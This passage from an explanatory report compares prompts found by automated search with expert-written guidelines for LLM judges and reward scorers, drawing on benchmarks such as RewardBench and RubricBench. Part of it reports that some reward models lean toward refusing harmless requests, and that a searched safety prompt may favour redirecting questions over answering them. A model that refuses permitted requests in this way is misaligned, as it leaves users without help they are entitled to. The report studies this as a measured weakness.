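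The larger advantage is that the people who wrote the guidelines could see which ones suited the test. If they had written the same five guidelines without access to RewardBench and kept them all, their prompt would have roughly tied the searched prompt on Safety (87.8 against 87.6) and lost to it overall (77.0 against 78.3). If they had instead picked the version with the highest overall score, they would have stopped at three guidelines and led by 2.6 points on Safety.

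Xu and colleagues may also have written some of the guidelines with the test in mind. A rule about puns and fictional settings isn't an obvious choice for a safety prompt, but it suits a benchmark full of harmless questions with alarming words. They don't say how they arrived at the rule, and it could equally have come from experience with models that refuse too much.

The search was tuned on a different kind of data, PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues explain that it has separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is more harmless, and which is better when the annotator weighs both. Xu and colleagues don't state which labels they used. If they used the harmlessness labels, a guideline that encourages helpful answers to harmless questions would improve accuracy in the search little, if at all, yet such questions make up a third of RewardBench's Safety section. The labels based on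 both would suit RewardBench better.

Most chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe, if GPT-4o-mini's classification is right. Many of the tuning pairs therefore contrast two degrees of harm, while most of the Safety pairs in RewardBench contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. The people could find out about this difference, but no information about it was available to the search.

### What a fair rerun would need

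The people and the search should work from the same preference pairs and be allowed to score the same number of prompts on them. In the earlier example, both would get the developer's 700 tuning pairs. The people could read the pairs, draft guidelines and revise them as often as that limit allowed. Each side would then submit one prompt before seeing any test scores.

The comparison needs several prompts from each method. Suppose true accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts from different searches, and the same across prompts from different writers. The difference between one searched prompt and one hand-written prompt then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, before any sampling noise in the test. With ten of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.9 points. The writers should include people who know the domain, since Xu and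 colleagues' guidelines may not be the best people can write. The proposer should be a current model, which would probably write better candidates than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

The test needs fresh preference pairs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) has requests that earlier benchmarks did not use and a new Safety section that covers both answering and refusing. Pairs held out from PKU-SafeRLHF that share no requests with the tuning set would separately measure how well each prompt does on the kind of data it was written for. If two prompts give different verdicts on 15% of pairs, 740 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy gap of 4 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same probability would require about 2,900 pairs.

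The results should also separate the pairs where refusing is right from those where helping is right. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would get 490 of the 740 Safety pairs in RewardBench right, or 66%. Some reward models lean toward refusing. Lambert and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 93.0% on the dangerous requests but only 41.6% on the harmless ones. The searched prompt may have the same weakness, because its guidelines contain several reasons to redirect a question and few to answer it. Xu and colleagues published only its total score.

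Finally, the rerun should include a prompt of four safety guidelines that the proposer writes in one attempt, without search. If this prompt does as well as the one found by search, then the 4.1-point gain came from having safety guidelines at all, and the preference pairs contributed nothing.

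## When a searched prompt beats hand-written guidelines

Most published searches have beaten baselines weaker than good hand-written guidelines. The baseline is usually a prompt with no guidelines, a sentence or two written quickly, or a stock judge prompt not adapted to the domain. Fewer researchers have compared a search with guidelines written by domain experts, as Xu and colleagues did for safety, and those comparisons have much more mixed results.

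### Compared with no guidelines or a short prompt

The bank Nubank uses LLM judges to check its customer-support agent. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tuned four of the judges' prompts with GEPA and compared them with brief, human-written starter prompts. Three specialists labelled each case, and the majority vote counted as correct. The table shows accuracy in percent on held-out cases.

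| What the judge checks | Labelled cases | Always the commoner label | Starter prompt | Searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

The gain on delivery data is too large to be chance. But the starter prompts were easy to beat, and one of them did worse than giving the same answer every time. The test set for customer input had 27 cases (30% of 90), so the searched prompt beat the constant answer by only three.

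Different models also agreed with one another more when they used a searched prompt. On card reissues, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745. Agreement between models doesn't replace checking against human judgments, because in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

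A short prompt may contain a simple mistake that the search can correct. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, reduced judges' errors on summaries and health-coaching conversations. Their example judge prompt asks for a consistency score from 0 to 5, but the human scores in that dataset run from 1 to 5. Correcting the scale alone could reduce the error there.

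If a short prompt already states the task completely, a search may not improve it. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, plain hand-written prompts averaged 74.5% on six reasoning and fact-checking tasks. Prompts from an error-driven search averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%, depending on the number of examples.

Larger gains over a judge with no guidelines come from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. Their method, RRD (recursive rubric decomposition), writes new criteria for every request:

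1. A model reads the request and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The method drops criteria that repeat others, and criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's.
4. After about 15 rejected proposals it stops, and weights the remaining criteria so that closely related ones don't count several times.

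RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.3% on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, and from 67.1% to 73.7% on PPE, which has about 10,200 human preference pairs. Llama 3.1 405B gained 7.4 points on JudgeBench and 4.0 on PPE.

The sample answers seem to matter a lot. When GPT-4o wrote criteria from the request alone, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 42.9%. When it also saw sample answers but did not refine the criteria further, it reached 66.8%, which accounts for 11.2 of the 17.7 points gained. On problems with a correct solution, the samples may simply have given it hints. RRD uses no preference labels, and Shen and colleagues did not test criteria written by people, so their results don't show whether RRD would beat an expert.

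### Compared with a stock judge prompt

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to label answers. Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the labels and looks for principles that would reproduce them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in a single pass instead of in rounds:

1. Show a model one labelled preference pair at a time and ask for several principles that would explain the choice.
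2. Group principles with similar meanings.
3. Pick one principle at random from each group.
4. Test each principle on the training pairs. For every pair, a model decides whether the principle favours the first answer, favours the second or is irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, and those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the top few.

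For the flatmate pair, step 1 might produce "Select the response that refuses to help with covert surveillance" and "Select the shorter response". Both explain the label, and step 4 shows which also fits the other pairs. Because the method scores each principle alone, it can keep a useful principle that a greedy search would have missed after a poor first choice. But it can also keep two principles that conflict, since it never tests principles together when choosing.

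Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find principles and another 65 to test them, with six random seeds. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as with a stock prompt that asks for the better answer. When they swapped every label, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the swapped labels using the new principles and 27% using the stock prompt. With 324 pairs for finding principles and 324 for testing them, the figures were 61% and 34%.

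The swapped labels are an extreme case, and a person who knew about the swap could have handled it easily. A judge that agrees with 27% of the labels would agree with about 73% if a program reversed its verdicts. The experiment shows that a search can discover an unexpected preference from a few dozen pairs, but not that it beats someone who already knows the preference.

The principles that a model proposed to explain the labels had to be tested on those labels. When Findeis and colleagues removed this testing (steps 4 and 5), accuracy fell on all the datasets they tried, and with unaligned labels it was no better than chance.

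Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, adapt the method to work from just 20 preference pairs. Their version produces a system prompt of 150 to 300 words that guides a model's answers. They also tested the principles in a judge, which counts how many principles each answer satisfies and picks the answer with more. The table compares this judge's accuracy with that of the same judge without principles.

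| Dataset | Test pairs | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | 300 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Code security | 300 | 0.450 | 0.667 |
| Psychotherapy responses | 300 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Stack Exchange answers | 300 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factual humility (Truthy-DPO) | 44 | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Average | | 0.773 | 0.806 |

The whole average gain comes from code security, where the judge did no better than chance without principles and so had a lot of room to improve. Across the other four datasets, the average falls from 0.853 to 0.841. The loss on Truthy-DPO is only two pairs. The judge also switches to counting when it receives principles, so either change could explain part of a gain or loss.

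Krishnan and colleagues also compared the system prompts with a stronger baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model's weights on preference pairs. They used about 1,000 pairs per dataset for this training. On general helpfulness, an LLM judge preferred the prompted model's answers to the original model's in 55% of cases, and preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original's in 70%. The prompted model still won 58% of direct comparisons with the fine-tuned one, but the confidence interval includes 50%.

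The judge was unreliable on this dataset, where its verdicts formed cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) about as often as random verdicts would. Even so, fine-tuning probably taught the model something about general helpfulness that a short list of rules did not express. On the other six datasets, the prompted model won 71% to 83% of direct comparisons, although on average the two methods beat the original model about equally often (70% and 71%).

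### Compared with guidelines written by experts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the largest lead for human-written rubrics in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 difficult preference pairs and had experts who hadn't seen the answers write a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no checks. They compared judges that had no rubric, wrote their own or used the experts' rubric. The figures are accuracies in percent.

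| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Seven judges each scored 22 to 28 points higher with expert rubrics than with model-written ones. The gap was widest on the roughly 80 safety pairs, where judges scored 25% to 39% with model-written rubrics and 89% to 95% with expert rubrics. Many scores are below 50% because the benchmark is weighted towards pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example by being longer or more confident.

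One request is for a program that converts every possible SQL query to another format. The expert rubric required the answer to admit that this is impossible, but the model's rubric required particular software libraries instead. As a result, the judge rejected an honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover every case.

Five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, which is strong evidence that models often omit criteria that experts think essential. The best of the five, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people curated. Sampling more rubrics didn't help, and GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. A prompt search will also miss a guideline it needs if its proposer never writes it.

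But RubricBench doesn't compare expert guidelines with a searched prompt. Nobody selected the models' rubrics by their accuracy on labelled pairs, and a search that showed errors to the proposer might have recovered some of the missing criteria. The experts also wrote a separate rubric for each request. A developer who writes four guidelines for a whole domain can't be nearly as specific, so her guidelines would probably have a smaller advantage over a searched prompt.

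The search did better in essay marking, which allows a more direct comparison. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, rewrote marking rubrics with greedy acceptance, using 100 essays for feedback and another 100 for selection. They started from the official rubric, a shortened version of it, or one sentence asking for a score. The table shows agreement with human marks on separate essays, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors most.

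| Starting rubric | ASAP: before | ASAP: after | TOEFL11: before | TOEFL11: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Shortened | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Searches that started from one sentence beat the official rubric on both datasets. However, the official rubrics were written for human markers, who usually discuss sample essays before they start. The result shows that guidelines for people may suit a model badly, but not that experts can't write good guidelines for a model. Of the five models that Harada and colleagues tested, four did better with the searched prompt than with the official rubric on ASAP, but only two did on TOEFL11.

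In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), people expanded a one-line prompt for the model to about ten lines, using guidelines and reasoning steps from their own calibration sessions. The optimiser MIPRO expanded the same line to about 40. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained 0.06 from the hand-written version and 0.44 from MIPRO's. Sonnet 3.7 gained 0.09 and 0.24. With extended thinking on, Sonnet 3.7 had the highest starting score of the three configurations, and it gained 0.09 from the hand-written version but only 0.02 from MIPRO's.

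Models can also write fairly good guidelines without prompt search. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that drafts content-moderation rules from web searches. In several domains, a drafted policy section kept much of the benefit of the expert-written section it replaced.

Experts' agreement with one another also varies, so it is not a fixed standard. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a model wrote rubrics for ranking the same clinical notes. In the first four experiments, two clinicians' rubrics produced more similar rankings (median rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's and the model's did (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, the correlations were 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and the model. Much of that reversal came from the clinicians agreeing less with one another.

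### Conditions that might favour the search

A search can improve accuracy most when the labels differ from the model's default preferences. The clearest case is AlpacaEval with swapped labels, whereas the original labels left almost no room for improvement. A low score for the seed prompt may indicate this difference, but noisy labels and questions that are too hard for the judge also lower the score. On Stack Exchange, the judge got 26% of pairs wrong without principles, and adding principles made it less accurate.

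A person who knows how the labels differ from the defaults can usually describe the difference in a sentence. The search is therefore most useful for preferences that annotators apply consistently but nobody has put into words. For example, a company's annotators may accept instructions for finding a tracker but reject the same instructions if they also explain how trackers avoid detection, and whoever wrote the guidelines may never have noticed this pattern.

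A weak starting prompt makes the gain larger, as it did for ESPO, but it doesn't give the search an advantage over people, because almost any sensible guideline improves on a prompt with no guidance about quality. Harada and colleagues provide some evidence that a minimal start can also lead to a better final prompt, perhaps because the official rubric's wording didn't constrain the proposer. It is therefore worth trying a search from a minimal prompt as well as from the existing guidelines, but the minimal prompt shouldn't be the only baseline.

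Krishnan and colleagues argue that their method needs preferences that a few explicit rules can state. The method's failure on general helpfulness supports this, since those requests share no single task. But such preferences are also the easiest for a person to write down, so this condition favors hand-written guidelines as well as searched prompts. It is also a poor predictor of whether the principles will help a judge. On Stack Exchange, their system prompts beat fine-tuning in 83% of comparisons, the highest rate of any dataset, yet the principles lowered the judge's accuracy.

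A developer needs many more preference pairs to check a guideline than to find one. Findeis and colleagues got no better results from 324 pairs than from 65, and Krishnan and colleagues saw no steady improvement between 10 and 50, so a few dozen pairs can evidently be enough to suggest a useful guideline. But if two prompts give different verdicts on 15% of pairs, a test on 65 pairs measures the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of 4.8 points. That would be too imprecise to detect most of the differences between a searched prompt and a good hand-written one.

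The labels also need to be consistent, but a search can do well on one person's consistent labels and still produce a prompt that agrees much less with someone else's. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders rate how intimate users' messages to a companion chatbot were. The coders gave the same label to only 34.8% of the messages. On 35 held-out messages, a prompt tuned on coder A's labels agreed with A 75.2% of the time and with B 41.0%. A prompt tuned on B's labels agreed with B 71.4% of the time and with A 51.4%. These results don't show which coder interpreted the guidelines better.

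Finally, the scorer must be able to follow the rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the swapped AlpacaEval labels, although it had the same principles as GPT-4o. Even the stronger judges in RubricBench got about 15% of pairs wrong when given the expert rubrics. Sometimes a judge marked an answer as failing a required check but still chose it for its better explanation.

This limitation applies equally to hand-written guidelines, but a search deals with it automatically. It scores every candidate prompt on the model that will use it, so a guideline that the model can't follow should fail to improve accuracy and be dropped. People who write guidelines by hand have to test their drafts on labelled pairs to get the same protection.

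### What the preference pairs leave out

A search cannot learn about harms that are missing from its data. If one request in a thousand concerns a particular harm, a random sample of 700 tuning pairs contains no example of it half the time. If the rate is one in a hundred, the sample contains about seven examples, and a guideline that corrects the scorer on all of them raises accuracy by only one point. An acceptance rule with a three-point margin would reject that guideline. Inverse Constitutional AI would also discard it, because the method by default drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs.

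An expert can write such a guideline after a single incident, or before any has happened. Someone who works with stalking victims would know that abusers sometimes pose as worried parents, and could write a rule about this without any labelled pairs. The safety results in RubricBench suggest that models are particularly likely to leave out rules about when to refuse.

Existing labels also don't reflect a policy that has just changed. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a content moderation dataset of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which have a different label after a policy change. Suppose the developer's company decides that its assistant may help parents monitor a young child's phone. Her old pairs still mark refusals as the better answers to those requests, so a search on them would reward guidelines that restore the old policy. A person could write the new rule by hand the same day.

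Hand-written guidelines are also easier to justify. If a user or a regulator asks why the scorer prefers refusals for a certain kind of request, "this sentence raised accuracy by two points" is a poor answer. A person who wrote the rule can explain its purpose and say which exceptions it should have. A search also makes it easy to overlook that choosing whose labels to tune on is a policy decision, which matters when coders disagree, as the two in CALICO did.

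A readable prompt does not solve this by itself. Krishnan and colleagues warn that people may treat readable rules as guarantees, even when the model doesn't follow them reliably. Rules written by an expert carry the same risk.

Expert time is expensive, and experts' instructions often fail to help a model. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), giving GPT-4o detailed annotation instructions for medical answers did not consistently improve its agreement with experts. People also struggle to improve prompts without labels to check against. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which only 9 of 20 participants had improved a labelling prompt's accuracy after four or more revisions.

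### Starting the search from expert guidelines

One compromise is to use the experts' guidelines as the seed prompt. Yuan and colleagues did this with a prompt generated from an expert codebook, which is a list of labels with rules for applying them. On four questions about users' self-disclosure, average agreement with coder A rose from 58.5% before the search to 73.8% with GEPA, 73.9% with MIPROv2 and 61.5% with OPRO. The search improved a lot on the codebook prompt, though part of the gain probably came from fitting coder A's habits.

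Harada and colleagues had less success with this approach. Starting the search from the official rubric gave worse final results than starting from one sentence, and on TOEFL11 the search made the official rubric slightly worse.

Starting the search from an expert's prompt also doesn't protect the expert's rules. A search that rewrites its prompt may delete the rule about abusers who pose as parents, since deleting it doesn't lower accuracy if the tuning set has no such pairs. A search that only appends guidelines keeps the rule, but a later guideline can contradict it. One remedy is to have the experts write a few dozen extra pairs about rare harms and new policies, and to reject any candidate prompt that leads the scorer to misjudge any of them. These pairs should not count towards pairwise accuracy, because they don't reflect how often such requests occur.

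### Using experts during and after the search

He and colleagues tested three ways for experts to help a model to revise a codebook. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook for labelling what tutors do in online lessons. He and colleagues went back to the first version and had six models use it to label 6,595 new utterances. They then picked out utterances on which the models disagreed, and tried the following:

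- The model revised the codebook, and the experts edited its revisions.
- The model wrote questions about the unclear cases, and revised the codebook using the experts' answers.
- The experts labelled the unclear cases and gave their reasons, and the model revised the codebook using both.

With the experts' six-month codebook, the models' labels matched the experts' for 57.8% of test utterances. Labels with reasons raised this to 64.9%, and the best version of question answering raised it to 60.5%. The experts made the test labels while developing their codebook, so the test should, if anything, have favoured that codebook. The new codebooks needed only a few additional hours of expert work.

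He and colleagues name only these two methods as beating the six-month codebook, not the editing of a model's revisions. A likely reason is that the model wrote those revisions without knowing which side of a disputed boundary the experts preferred. Two automatic optimisers that had no expert labels did even worse, producing prompts that performed below the first version of the codebook. Expert knowledge seems to be most useful before the model writes the guidelines.

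The same approach would suit a search on preference pairs. Gupta and colleagues gave GEPA the specialists' written explanations along with their labels, although they did not test how much the explanations helped. To choose which pairs an expert should explain, the developer can use the disagreement score of He and colleagues. For n models and two possible verdicts, it is:

```
D = −( pA log2 pA + pB log2 pB ) / log2 n
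```

Here pA and pB are the shares of models that prefer each answer. With six models, a three-to-three split scores 0.39, a five-to-one split scores 0.25, and a unanimous verdict scores 0. The expert starts with the highest-scoring pairs.

Selecting pairs by disagreement would miss the flatmate pair if all six models preferred the answer with the spying instructions, because D would be 0. Labels depart most from the models' defaults on pairs that every model gets wrong, so the expert should also see a random sample of pairs. Pairs with high disagreement are harder than average, which makes them useful to the proposer but unsuitable for estimating the scorer's accuracy.

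Experts can also edit the prompt the search returns. CALICO supports this by showing each proposed change next to the current prompt and saving only the changes a person approves. Yuan and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users, so it is unclear how well people spot bad guidelines this way. For the developer's safety prompt, an expert might delete a guideline that rewards length, narrow one that leads to too many refusals, and add the missing rule about abusers who pose as parents.

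Such edits can remove the gain that justified the search. A clumsy sentence may have corrected the scorer, and a more elegant version may not work as well. The developer should therefore score the edited prompt on the tuning pairs again before the final test against the experts' original guidelines. If the edited prompt scores a point or two lower but covers a serious harm that the pairs don't contain, she may still have good reason to use it.
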